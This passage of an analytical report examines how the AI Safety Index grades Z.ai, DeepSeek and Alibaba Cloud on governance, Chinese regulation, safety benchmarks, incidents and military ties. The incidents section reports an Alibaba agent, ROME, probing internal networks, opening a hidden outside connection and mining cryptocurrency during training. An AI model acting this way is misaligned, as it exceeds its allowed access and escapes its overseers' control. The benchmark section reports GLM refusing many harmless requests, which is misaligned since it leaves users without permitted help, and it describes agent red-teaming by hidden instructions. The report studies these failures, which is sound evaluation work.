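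Alibaba also has a link to the state. In 2023, a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China took a 1% stake in one of the group's media subsidiaries, though the fund is not known to hold a stake in the cloud business. Alibaba Cloud still received the best governance grade of the three. Reviewers may have had unstated views about the Chinese state, but American and French companies with similarly thin records received the same grades, so such views are not needed to explain them.

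### Do the criteria favour American legal forms?

The indicator's main example of a binding commitment is the public benefit corporation, an American legal form with no direct Chinese equivalent. China's Company Law requires companies to take full account of the interests of employees, consumers and other stakeholders, and to accept social responsibility. But this duty applies to every company and is too general to settle whether a particular model should be released.

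This puts the Chinese companies at some disadvantage against Anthropic and OpenAI, but it cannot explain why they scored below Google DeepMind and Meta, which are also ordinary for-profit companies. Google DeepMind received a C- in both editions.

Comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind gives a rough idea of how much a company's legal form affects its score. In December their whistleblowing policies scored almost the same for quality, 4.8 and 4.9, but OpenAI scored 0.74 points higher in the domain. Part of that gap was probably because OpenAI had published its policy and Google DeepMind had not. Even if Z.ai gained the full 0.74 points by changing its structure, its overall score would rise by only 0.12, from 0.88 to about 1.0, on the border between a D- and a D.

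China has no benefit corporation, but the companies could still build safety commitments into their governance. Alibaba's partnership shows that the company can give a special body lasting power over its board. Liang could write a safety purpose into DeepSeek's articles of association, though as the controlling owner he could later remove it. Z.ai would need two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting to change its articles, so a commitment there would be harder both to adopt and to remove.

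A better objection is that the institute recorded little about the structures these companies already have. The indicator is supposed to cover ownership, and DeepSeek's could count in its favour. A founder without outside investors can delay a model without worrying about the share price, although there may be nobody to restrain him if he decides to rush. A reviewer could reasonably disagree with either point, but the entry "For-profit company" leaves out the facts needed to consider them.

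### Is answering to the state a form of accountability?

One could argue that Chinese companies don't need a trust or a special charter because they answer to the government. A regulator that can suspend a service has more control over managers than trustees whose powers shareholders can change, and the regulator doesn't depend on the company's profits. The December panel accepted part of this argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers commended some practices that Chinese law requires and thought domestic rules gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators.

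The American examples also depend partly on the state. OpenAI's critics turned to two attorneys general because they can go to court to protect a charity's purpose. It would be inconsistent to count that as accountability but dismiss all government supervision in China.

The indicator measures what a company has bound itself to do, and obeying the law in general doesn't count. Google and Meta must also obey regulators, and they get no credit for it here. A regulator helps only if it knows about the danger and has decided to act on it, which is less certain without a binding national rule on the most severe AI risks. In its survey response for the December edition, Z.ai said it was willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. The Future of Life Institute later described complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". That comment was about plans for existential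 risk, but it applies just as well here.

The state's role as an investor adds a conflict of interest. A city fund that backs Z.ai may want jobs, local industry and a return on its money, which are all reasons to release competitive models quickly. The Communist Party can also influence companies through Party organisations inside them, which Chinese law requires companies to support. That influence could make a company more or less cautious, and outsiders cannot check which.

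By the indicator's own criteria, the institute is right not to treat state supervision as a substitute for a binding commitment. A company could combine the two. Z.ai, for example, could publish a rule that names who decides on each release, gives an independent committee the power to delay it, and requires the company to tell the regulator when the committee objects. Such a rule would not require a new legal form, and it would answer the question left blank in the institute's current entry.

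## How the index counts Chinese regulation

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index can credit a Chinese developer for obeying Chinese law, but this only helps where the law requires something an indicator measures. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud benefit from the rule that AI-generated content must be labelled in China. The law doesn't help them on tests for dangerous capabilities, because the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that requires such tests.

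The law also did little for them in Existential Safety, where all three received an F in July 2026.

### From a warning to a summary of the law

When the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in July 2025, it cautioned that it was scoring them on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which it considered far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on self-governance. The United States and the United Kingdom had passed no comparable regulation at the time.

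Before December 2025, readers had to decide for themselves how much to adjust the grades for Chinese regulation. That month, the Future of Life Institute began including summaries of the relevant Chinese rules in the panel's grading sheets. It kept the summaries in July 2026 and added American state laws.

The institute sorts the Chinese rules into five types. The table shows what it lists under each type for the two subjects.

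| Type | Force | Labelling AI-generated content | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | Binding, with penalties | Rules on synthetic content and a compulsory labelling standard | None |
| Local rules | Binding, but mostly meant to promote the industry | None | A Shenzhen rule that does not cover the three companies |
| Voluntary standards | Not binding, though regulators refer to them | None | None |
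| Drafts | Not yet in force | None | A Shanghai draft standard and a national one on model alignment |
| Policy guidance | Not binding | None | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |

The types differ less in practice than in name. A company that breaks a national rule can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, have its service suspended, or be removed from app stores. Voluntary standards have no penalties of their own, but regulators use one of them, GB/T 45654-2025, to judge whether a company has properly carried out a compulsory security assessment. A company that ignores policy guidance may lose subsidies or government contracts.

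The institute does not tell reviewers how many points any of this is worth. It says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow drafts and standards that are not yet in force. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them.

The summaries may have raised the Chinese companies' grades at first. Between July and December 2025, Z.ai's overall score rose by 0.50 points and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while the five non-Chinese companies gained 0.11 on average. But Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, and Sharon Li joined the panel for the December edition, and some of the indicators changed, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

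Some of the largest gains also came where the law had least to offer. In Risk Assessment, Z.ai rose from an F to a D+ and DeepSeek from an F to a D, although the summary for that domain listed no binding rule that applied to them. Both companies then lost those gains in July 2026, when the panel received almost the same summary. (It still referred to DeepSeek's R1, although the panel was grading V4.)

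### How the labelling law earns a "Yes"

The watermarking indicator covers whether a company marks AI-generated text and images so that people can tell where they came from. The institute looks at which marking systems companies use, how reliably the marks can be detected, and whether the public can use the detection tools.

Chinese law sets specific rules for marking AI-generated content. Companies that offer services for generating or editing content must add built-in marks and keep logs. If the content could confuse people, they must also label it prominently. Nobody may remove the marks. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out where the visible labels go and requires each file's metadata to include a tag showing that AI generated the content, codes or names for the provider and distributor, and identification numbers.

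On this basis, the Future of Life Institute gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a shared "Yes" for both text and images. The entry explains the standard and notes that the government has acted against companies that broke it, but it doesn't describe any of the three companies' own systems.

Google DeepMind also gets a "Yes", for SynthID. When a model writes text, SynthID slightly changes the model's choice of words to leave a pattern that a detector can find. The institute found no text watermark at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. OpenAI has developed one but has not deployed it, partly because it fears the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to write in English.

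The three Chinese companies therefore do better than Anthropic on this indicator. Reviewers have good reason to credit them without seeing their systems. The law requires the practice and the authorities enforce it, so reviewers can reasonably assume that large, well-known companies mostly comply.

The "Yes" is somewhat generous. The Chinese standard requires hidden metadata in the file but makes a hidden mark within the content optional. OpenAI also adds metadata to its images, but the institute records that as "No watermarking", noting that people can remove it. Chinese companies must also add visible labels, which may justify some of the difference in ratings, but their metadata deserves no more credit than OpenAI's.

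The labelling duty also applies to companies that provide a service. If someone downloads DeepSeek V4 and runs it on their own computer, DeepSeek no longer controls whether the model's text output carries a label.

The watermarking indicator can't raise a company's overall grade by much. It is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. If all nine counted equally, improving from the equivalent of an F to an A on watermarking would add 0.44 points to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score.

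The Future of Life Institute reports that in December 2025 reviewers praised the Chinese companies' compliance with the labelling rules and, in the Information Sharing domain, credited China's compulsory incident reporting. The institute mentions neither in its account of the reviewers' July comments.

### No binding rule on dangerous-capability tests

A law would help in the same way on dangerous-capability evaluations only if it made them compulsory. The Future of Life Institute had found no such requirement in China's binding national rules when it stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

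A binding Shenzhen rule requires companies to assess high-risk AI applications in advance, but it does not specify which risks to look for. It also does not cover the three companies' models. Z.ai registered its models in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba registered theirs in Zhejiang province.

The Shanghai draft standard comes closer to what the index measures. It lists several dangerous abilities, including writing malicious software, helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, deceiving people, and self-replication. But its more detailed requirements cover only cyberattacks, such as writing phishing emails, cracking passwords and exploiting security holes, so a developer could meet them without testing whether its model can help develop biological weapons.

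The draft describes a sensible process. A company would form an evaluation committee, decide what to test, run the tests and write a report. The report would explain the methods, analyse false positives and false negatives, and suggest improvements. If Alibaba Cloud had published such a report on Qwen 3.5 Max, the panel would have had much more to assess than a column of "Not Mentioned" entries. However, the draft would become only a recommended standard, and the institute is unsure whether it would apply outside Shanghai.

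The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 published in 2025, covers a wider range of severe risks. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it asks developers to test regularly whether their models could escape human control. But it is guidance, so a company that skips the tests breaks no law. TC260 has since published version 3.0, which is also guidance.

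China is working on further standards, including a recommended national standard for evaluating the alignment of language models, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions. That standard was still being drafted in December 2025 and had reached the review stage by the July edition.

The institute slightly understates what Chinese standards cover when it writes, in its Risk Assessment summary, that no national standard, even a voluntary one, explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI. In its Safety Frameworks sheet, it describes a voluntary risk-management standard with an appendix that lists weapons development and loss of control among the risks. The understatement probably made little difference to the grades. The standard helps organisations choose methods for finding risks and work out their possible consequences, but the institute doesn't mention any specific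 test that the standard requires.

Reviewers could infer labelling practices from the law, but they had no legal basis for assuming that the companies had tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Entries for those tests stayed empty unless the companies themselves supplied the information.

### What the Existential Safety grades measure

The Existential Safety domain has four indicators:

- Existential Safety Strategy covers whether a company has published a credible and detailed plan for preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI, including how it would keep such systems under control.
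- Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions covers the technical measures a company uses to detect and stop harmful behaviour by models that its own staff are using.
- Technical AI Safety Research covers published research on extreme risks, such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.
- Supporting External Safety Research covers the help a company gives independent researchers, for example through funding, mentoring or access to its models.

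The panel has very little Chinese law to consider on any of these. The summary for this domain contains only policy guidance and speeches. The Governance Framework 2.0 calls for strictly preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. Premier Li Qiang said that technology must remain a tool under human control. The institute also cites a speech in which Xi Jinping called for "independent, controllable" AI hardware and software. In context, he seems to mean reducing China's dependence on foreign chips and software, not keeping AI under human control.

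In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, failed. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which scored higher only because they had published more research and given outside researchers more support.

This limits how much even generous credit for Chinese law could raise a company's grade. A government plan might partly make up for a missing company strategy, but it can't replace research that a company hasn't done. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek could improve their grades on two of the four indicators by publishing safety research and supporting independent researchers, without writing a plan for superintelligence.

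All three companies release open-weight models, which the institute has counted as support for outside safety research. Two of the December reviewers questioned that approach because releasing the weights of very capable models might do more harm than good.

In December, the Future of Life Institute published decimal scores for this domain, which are consistent with averages of six reviewers' grades. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored exactly 0, so every reviewer must have failed them. Z.ai scored 0.33, or about 2.0 points across six grades, so one or two reviewers must have given it a passing grade. Meta also scored 0.33, and xAI scored 0.40.

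The failing grades account for only a small part of the gap between the Chinese companies and the leader, Anthropic. In July, Anthropic's D+ in this domain was worth less than 1.7 points. Even if Z.ai had scored zero, the domain would account for less than 0.3 of the 1.78-point gap between the two companies' overall scores.

### Is "complete passivity" a fair description?

The institute applies the phrase to complete reliance on government guidance in its recommendations to all three Chinese companies. The description seems too harsh for Z.ai. In December, the company was already developing a plan for existential risk. Reviewers found then that it had described a fairly concrete way of monitoring and controlling its models, though they considered it inadequate for "powerful scheming AI". The July report itself credits Z.ai with some measures against threats from models in internal use.

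DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have published no strategy for existential risk and did not answer the institute's questionnaire. They may have decided to leave the problem to the government, but they may also have private plans or have given the subject little thought.

The underlying criticism is still reasonable. A developer knows more about its unreleased models than a regulator does and may be the first to see signs that one is behaving dangerously. If it has no plan, it could lose time waiting for instructions. Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency is useful as part of a plan, but someone at the company still has to notice the emergency and tell the authorities.

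### Should binding law count for more than a pledge?

There is a good argument that the index should give binding law more credit than voluntary promises, which companies can break freely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and Zhipu missed the deadline it accepted in Seoul. A Chinese company that stops labelling its content risks a fine or the suspension of its service. In Safety Frameworks, reviewers gave companies some credit just for signing voluntary commitments, so it would be strange to ignore binding law.

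The Future of Life Institute seems to have become less favorable toward Chinese law. In December, it presented legally required practices as a strength. In July, it told each of the three companies that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". A supporter of Chinese regulation could answer that a safeguard benefits the public whether or not the company chose it.

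China's binding rules mostly address dangers other than severe risks, which weakens this argument. They require companies to register algorithms, assess security before launching a service, keep records of training data, label content and make their models refuse certain requests. The rules on refusals come closest to addressing severe risks, but a model that passes a check on refusals may still have dangerous abilities that people can use by bypassing its safeguards or retraining its open weights.

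A law also doesn't guarantee compliance. China's rules on generative AI forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information, but a national cybersecurity centre publicly named Zhipu's chatbot Qingyan for collecting more than its users had authorised. The case shows that Chinese authorities check on companies, and that reviewers still need evidence of what a company does.

The contrast the institute drew in July 2025 between a regulated China and an unregulated United States has also weakened. The institute's latest grading sheets cite laws from California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to report on catastrophic risks. Although these are state laws, they address more directly than China's national rules the severe risks that the index emphasises.

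Reviewers are therefore right to credit Chinese law for labelling but not for dangerous-capability testing. If China made tests like those in the Shanghai draft compulsory nationwide and extended them to biological weapons, reviewers could reasonably assume that the three companies were running them. Reviewers would still not know the results unless the companies published their reports.

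## Safety benchmark scores and the current-harms grade

In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- in Current Harms, their best grade in any domain, and DeepSeek received a D-. Four of the domain's nine indicators are safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the developer's help. A Chinese model came first on two of them.

A company with good benchmark results can still get a poor grade because of the other indicators, including its record on privacy, incidents and military work.

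### What the benchmarks measure

Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. HarmBench uses jailbreaks to try to get a model to answer harmful requests, SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly harmful requests, and AnthropicRedTeam uses hostile prompts. BBQ tests for social prejudice. A question might mention a nurse and an engineer and ask which is bad at maths. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Two language models rate the answers to every test except BBQ, which has fixed correct answers.

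AIR-Bench 2024 consists of 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies. The categories include cyberattacks, surveillance and defamation. Every request is meant to break a policy, and the score is the share of requests that the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1.0.

TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to test models for truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

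On the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lower scores are better. It averages six tests:

- Agent Red Teaming attacks a model that is working as an agent, for example by hiding instructions in the material it reads.
- The virology test asks expert-level questions that specialists have marked as too dangerous to answer.
- The miscalibration test compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on 2,500 difficult academic questions.
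- MASK puts pressure on a model to lie about what it believes.
- Machiavelli measures deception in text-based games.
- TextQuests measures needlessly harmful behaviour in text-based adventure games.

A virology result of 100 almost certainly means that the model refused nothing. The Future of Life Institute describes the result as a refusal rate, which would make a high number good, but the number goes into an average where low is good.

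These six tests are useful because their results don't automatically improve as models become more capable, so a developer can't easily pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

### The July 2026 results

The institute collected the benchmark results between 14 and 31 May 2026. It had none for Meta's Muse Spark.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | TrustLLM (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | Developer's Current Harms grade |
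|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview (Alibaba Cloud) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 (five tests) | C- |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
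| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available | D- |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Qwen led HELM Safety and came second on TrustLLM, and GLM led AIR-Bench. TrustLLM hardly separates the models, since all of them except Mistral's scored between 0.57 and 0.62. On the dashboard, the three Chinese models were close to Gemini but far behind Claude and GPT-5.5.

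Small differences between the averages mean little, and two of Gemini's figures look unreliable. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, which is worse than guessing, so the automatic marking probably failed to recognise its answers. Gemini's HELM average of 0.87 leaves out BBQ, while DeepSeek's includes a BBQ score of only 0.49. On the other four tests, DeepSeek did slightly better than Gemini.

Gemini's published AIR-Bench average is 0.77, but its scores in the benchmark's four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. No weighted average of those scores could be as low as 0.77, so Gemini probably did better than DeepSeek, even though the table ranks DeepSeek higher.

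The benchmark scores are for GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, not the GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max that the institute lists under dangerous-capability tests.

### What GLM's refusals hide

Scores differ much more on the individual tests than in the averages. The table lists the components of HELM Safety, then those of the dashboard.

| Test | Better score | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6-max-preview | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
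|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Higher | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Higher | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| BBQ | Higher | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Higher | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | Higher | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Agent Red Teaming | Lower | 44.5 | 68.0 | No result | 75.8 | 90.9 |
| Virology test | Lower | 42.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
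| Miscalibration | Lower | 28.1 | 50.3 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
| MASK | Lower | 17.1 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| Machiavelli | Lower | 56.0 | 55.7 | 60.1 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| TextQuests | Lower | 20.8 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 26.2 |

GLM's 0.94 on AIR-Bench looks less impressive beside its 0.46 on XSTest, the lowest XSTest score of the eight models. AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so refusing too much doesn't lower a model's score. A model that refused every request would score 1.0 on AIR-Bench and 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and GLM's two results are not far from those scores.

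A model like that would be safe in a narrow sense but not much use. A nurse who asked what dose of a painkiller is dangerous might get no answer. She might then turn to a model with weaker safeguards, which would make the refusal pointless.

Excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation. GLM also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, where refusing everything should earn full marks, and it did worse than Claude, Gemini and Qwen on HarmBench. It may refuse some harmless requests while answering some harmful ones. Or it may have often given incomplete or confusing answers, which the language models used as raters marked down. The published averages don't show which explanation is right.

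The Chinese rules on refusals may have made GLM more cautious, but they apply to DeepSeek too, and it scored only 0.78 on AIR-Bench.

GLM did very well on honesty. Its 15.8 on MASK was slightly better than Claude's 17.1, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 9.9.

### Qwen's missing test and DeepSeek's weakness against attacks

Qwen's dashboard score of 56.3, where lower is better, looks better than it should because it leaves out Agent Red Teaming, a test on which most other models got one of their worst results. On the other five tests, GLM averages 50.3, DeepSeek 54.1 and Gemini 55.6, so Qwen is behind all three and ahead only of Mistral.

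Qwen's average would have been 59.6 if it had matched GLM's 75.8 on Agent Red Teaming, and 62.1 if it had matched DeepSeek's 90.9, which is still worse than DeepSeek's average. Qwen's 0.99 on HarmBench suggests that it resists attacks well in conversation, but it may not resist them as well when it acts as an agent that reads websites and operates software.

Qwen was also the most poorly calibrated of the three Chinese models, with 66.3. A user can't rely on how confident it sounds.

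DeepSeek's worst results mostly came on tests that used deliberate attacks. It scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, but only 0.68 on HarmBench and 90.9 on Agent Red Teaming. It usually refuses a harmful request made openly but is much easier to trick. It did better on other benchmarks, with the second-highest ethics score on TrustLLM (0.79, behind Claude's 0.89) and a better result on MASK than Gemini or Grok.

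### How the scores become a grade

The institute says benchmark performance separated the companies most clearly in this domain. Reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's results stronger than expected, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's significantly worse than the other companies'. That judgment is fair to Mistral, which came last on all four benchmarks, but harsher on DeepSeek, whose averages were close to those of Google DeepMind, which got a C.

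The grading scale may partly explain this. It describes a C as "reasonable robustness" and a D as "weak robustness", where robustness means resistance to attacks, and DeepSeek did badly on attack tests. But Grok also scored 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming. A reviewer who gave more weight to honesty than to attacks could easily have placed DeepSeek higher.

Meta and xAI show how much the other indicators can matter. Meta received a D- with no benchmark results, and xAI received an F although Grok had the third-best dashboard score. Reviewers criticised xAI because Grok had generated sexualised images on a large scale, including images of children, and criticised Meta over the safety of minors.

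The difference between DeepSeek's D- and Z.ai's C- was between 0.7 and 1.3 points, or 0.12 to 0.22 points of the overall score. This accounts for about a quarter to a half of Z.ai's 0.41-point overall lead over DeepSeek.

### Open weights count both for and against a company

One indicator covers whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning (further training). A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own platform can keep its safety filters running, but one that releases its model's weights needs safeguards that resist tampering.

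According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released the full weights of their most capable models without tamper-resistant safeguards. Alibaba Cloud keeps the weights of its flagship Max model private but has released less capable models from the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series, also without such safeguards.

The same releases also count in a company's favor on the privacy indicator. One of its two parts covers whether users can run a company's best model on their own hardware, which keeps their data from reaching the developer. DeepSeek and Z.ai get a "Yes", while the institute notes that Alibaba Cloud offers only its less powerful models this way.

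The other part covers whether companies train on what users type. All nine do so by default for ordinary accounts, though OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempt some business customers. Only Alibaba's entry says users can't opt out, although the company removes identifying details before training.

On balance, open weights probably lower a company's grade slightly. If a reviewer weights every indicator equally, a company that releases its weights loses credit on the whole fine-tuning indicator and gains credit on only half of the privacy indicator. The privacy benefit also goes mostly to organisations with enough hardware to run a large model, while people who use DeepSeek's app still send the company their conversations. A model whose safeguards somebody has removed, however, could harm anyone.

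A reviewer who cares most about independence from large technology companies could reasonably disagree. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got the same grade with opposite policies on their flagship models, so those policies don't seem to have determined the grade.

### Incidents at the three companies

In the most unusual incident, an Alibaba agent called ROME began probing the company's internal networks during a routine training run, without being instructed to. It set up a hidden connection from an Alibaba cloud server to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency.

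Alibaba's firewall detected the incident before the researchers did, reporting a burst of security violations. The suspicious traffic repeatedly coincided with particular training episodes. The researchers described the incident in a paper on their training system, and reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it".

That credit seems deserved, because if reviewers punished every company that reported such behaviour, the next one would have a good reason to keep quiet. Still, it is not reassuring that the researchers relied on a general security system to learn what their own model was doing.

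DeepSeek's main incident was an ordinary security failure. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could open one of its databases online without a password. The database held more than a million records, including users' conversations in readable form and access keys for other systems. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers sent messages to addresses they guessed. DeepSeek closed the database within about half an hour but never replied.

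DeepSeek fixed the leak quickly, which counts in its favour, but its silence counts against it. The leak became public in early 2025, well before V4, so it is stronger evidence about how the company handled data then than about its current model. The institute also lists cyberattacks that forced DeepSeek to limit new registrations, although being attacked isn't in itself a safety failure.

The only incident listed for Z.ai is excessive data collection by its chatbot Qingyan. The institute includes it under both privacy and incidents, so a reviewer could easily count it twice.

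The grading sheet also describes a good emergency system under Alibaba Cloud's name, but the answer is almost certainly Z.ai's. The company described can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this in the past year. It has a named commander, staff on call day and night, and 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological ones. The institute cites its questionnaire as the source, but Z.ai answered the questionnaire and Alibaba didn't. The institute also praises Z.ai elsewhere for its incident response. A reviewer who relied on the sheet alone might have credited Alibaba.

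None of the incidents listed for the three Chinese companies involves a death. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over suicides, and a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children, with penalties of $375 million. The comparison favours the Chinese companies, though it partly reflects how often people sue technology companies in the United States and how widely the press covers the lawsuits.

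### Allegations of military ties

The military indicator covers both a company's defence work and the rules it sets for that work. The evidence is largely announced contracts for the American companies and Mistral, but mostly claims by the US government for the Chinese companies. The institute warns reviewers that some entries depend on disputed or unverified reports.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department placed Zhipu and ten affiliated organisations on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The department claimed that their AI research was advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu said it strongly disagreed and that the decision had no factual basis.

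The allegations against Alibaba are more recent. In October 2025, the Pentagon told Congress that Alibaba belonged on a list of companies that help the Chinese military. A month later, the Financial Times reported a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper couldn't verify this, and Alibaba called the claims "completely false".

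Alibaba has a documented link with the state-owned arms company Norinco. The two founded a company together in 2015 and worked on uses of China's satellite navigation system in 2019. Both projects predate Qwen.

DeepSeek has not responded to questions about its alleged military ties. In 2025, Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology, and Chinese military hospitals have used its models. Neither case proves that DeepSeek cooperated, because anyone can download the weights. A US official alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek had given China's military and intelligence services access to more than its open models. As of June 2026, the United States had not put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist.

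American officials have an obvious interest in making these accusations, as the companies do in denying them, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The accusations probably had little effect on the grades, since reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which still got the highest grade in the domain.

The institute lists no policy on military use for any of the three, which is a clearer weakness. Anthropic rules out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A Chinese company could publish similar limits for its own services, though it could not enforce them on people who run its open models privately.

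### How far behaviour and documentation diverge

The published scores allow a rough comparison between Current Harms and the other five domains, which depend more on documents. Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and C- in Current Harms, so its other five scores must have averaged about 0.7, roughly a point or more below its Current Harms score. The same is true of Alibaba Cloud.

DeepSeek averaged about 0.4 in the other domains, 0.3 to 0.6 points below its Current Harms score. The difference was at most 0.4 points for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI did about as well or slightly better in the other domains. So the Chinese companies, especially Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, do much better on what outsiders can measure themselves.

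Alibaba Cloud has the widest gap between its benchmark scores and its published safety work. Qwen's HELM results match those of the best American models, yet the company has published no dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model and no safety framework. Qwen looks good partly because its agent test is missing, but even a poor result there would leave its other scores strong.

Z.ai documents more than its Chinese competitors, but the behaviour of its model, GLM, is harder to judge. GLM refuses nearly everything on one benchmark and handles harmless requests badly on another. Z.ai's C- seems about right for such mixed results.

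DeepSeek's behaviour and documentation are both weak, so the gap between them is smaller. But V4's results are closer to Gemini's than their grades are, so DeepSeek makes the model look somewhat worse than it is by saying almost nothing about safety.

### What benchmarks cannot show about severe risk

The virology test comes closest to measuring a severe risk, and all three Chinese models did very badly on it. GLM refused most of the requests in AIR-Bench but almost none of the dangerous virology questions. This may be because an expert's question about a failed experiment looks like ordinary science, while many AIR-Bench requests look obviously improper. Gemini did no better, and GPT-5.5 scored 84. Only Claude and Grok refused more than half of the questions.

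Even this result shows only that the models were willing to answer. Dangerous-capability tests are needed to measure whether the answers were correct and would help someone make a weapon. A model that answers every question wrongly is less dangerous than one that refuses 90% of them and answers the rest correctly.

Averages also hide the rare failures that matter most. If every request counts equally, GLM's score of 0.94 on AIR-Bench means it didn't properly refuse about 340 requests. An answer that defames a politician lowers the score as much as one that helps an attacker write malware.

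Once someone retrains an open model such as GLM, its AIR-Bench score no longer applies. Open models also did worst in a new tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which iAfrica reported on in December 2026. The tracker showed large differences between the models.

The institute itself advises treating benchmark results as a floor, and one reviewer considered good scores a sign of only "basic functionality". ROME is a good example of what the benchmarks miss. It went beyond its assigned task during training, before anyone would normally run a safety benchmark, and nobody had attacked it or asked it to do anything harmful.

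## Unanswered surveys and reliance on public English-language evidence

Outsiders can run safety benchmarks without a developer's help, but they can't see its internal plans, monitoring or emergency procedures. The Future of Life Institute therefore sends each company a survey. In 2026 Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

Z.ai reported more safety work than it has published, including an internal plan for controlling very advanced AI. This did little to raise its overall score, which was only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud's. The institute relied mostly on English-language sources for its evidence on disclosure, so it may have missed relevant Chinese documents. But some of the clearest gaps involve survey answers the institute already had, which it either left out of an entry or printed under the wrong company.

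### Who answers the survey

The institute describes the survey as having 35 questions, though the published version has 34. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about testing by outsiders before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most are multiple-choice. Companies can skip questions, add explanations and link to documents.

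The institute asks companies not to include confidential information, because it publishes all responses after grading. A company therefore can't use the survey to show the panel a private test report.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered | Answered |
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Answered |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | No answer | Answered |
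| xAI | Answered | No answer |
| Alibaba Cloud | No answer | No answer |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer |
| Mistral | Not in the index | No answer |

Z.ai has answered the survey for longer than most companies, having also taken part in the first edition in 2024, as Zhipu. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) wrote that five leading companies had participated "for the first time", probably meaning that the number had never been so high. In that edition, the institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for completing the survey, which suggests that they had skipped the previous one.

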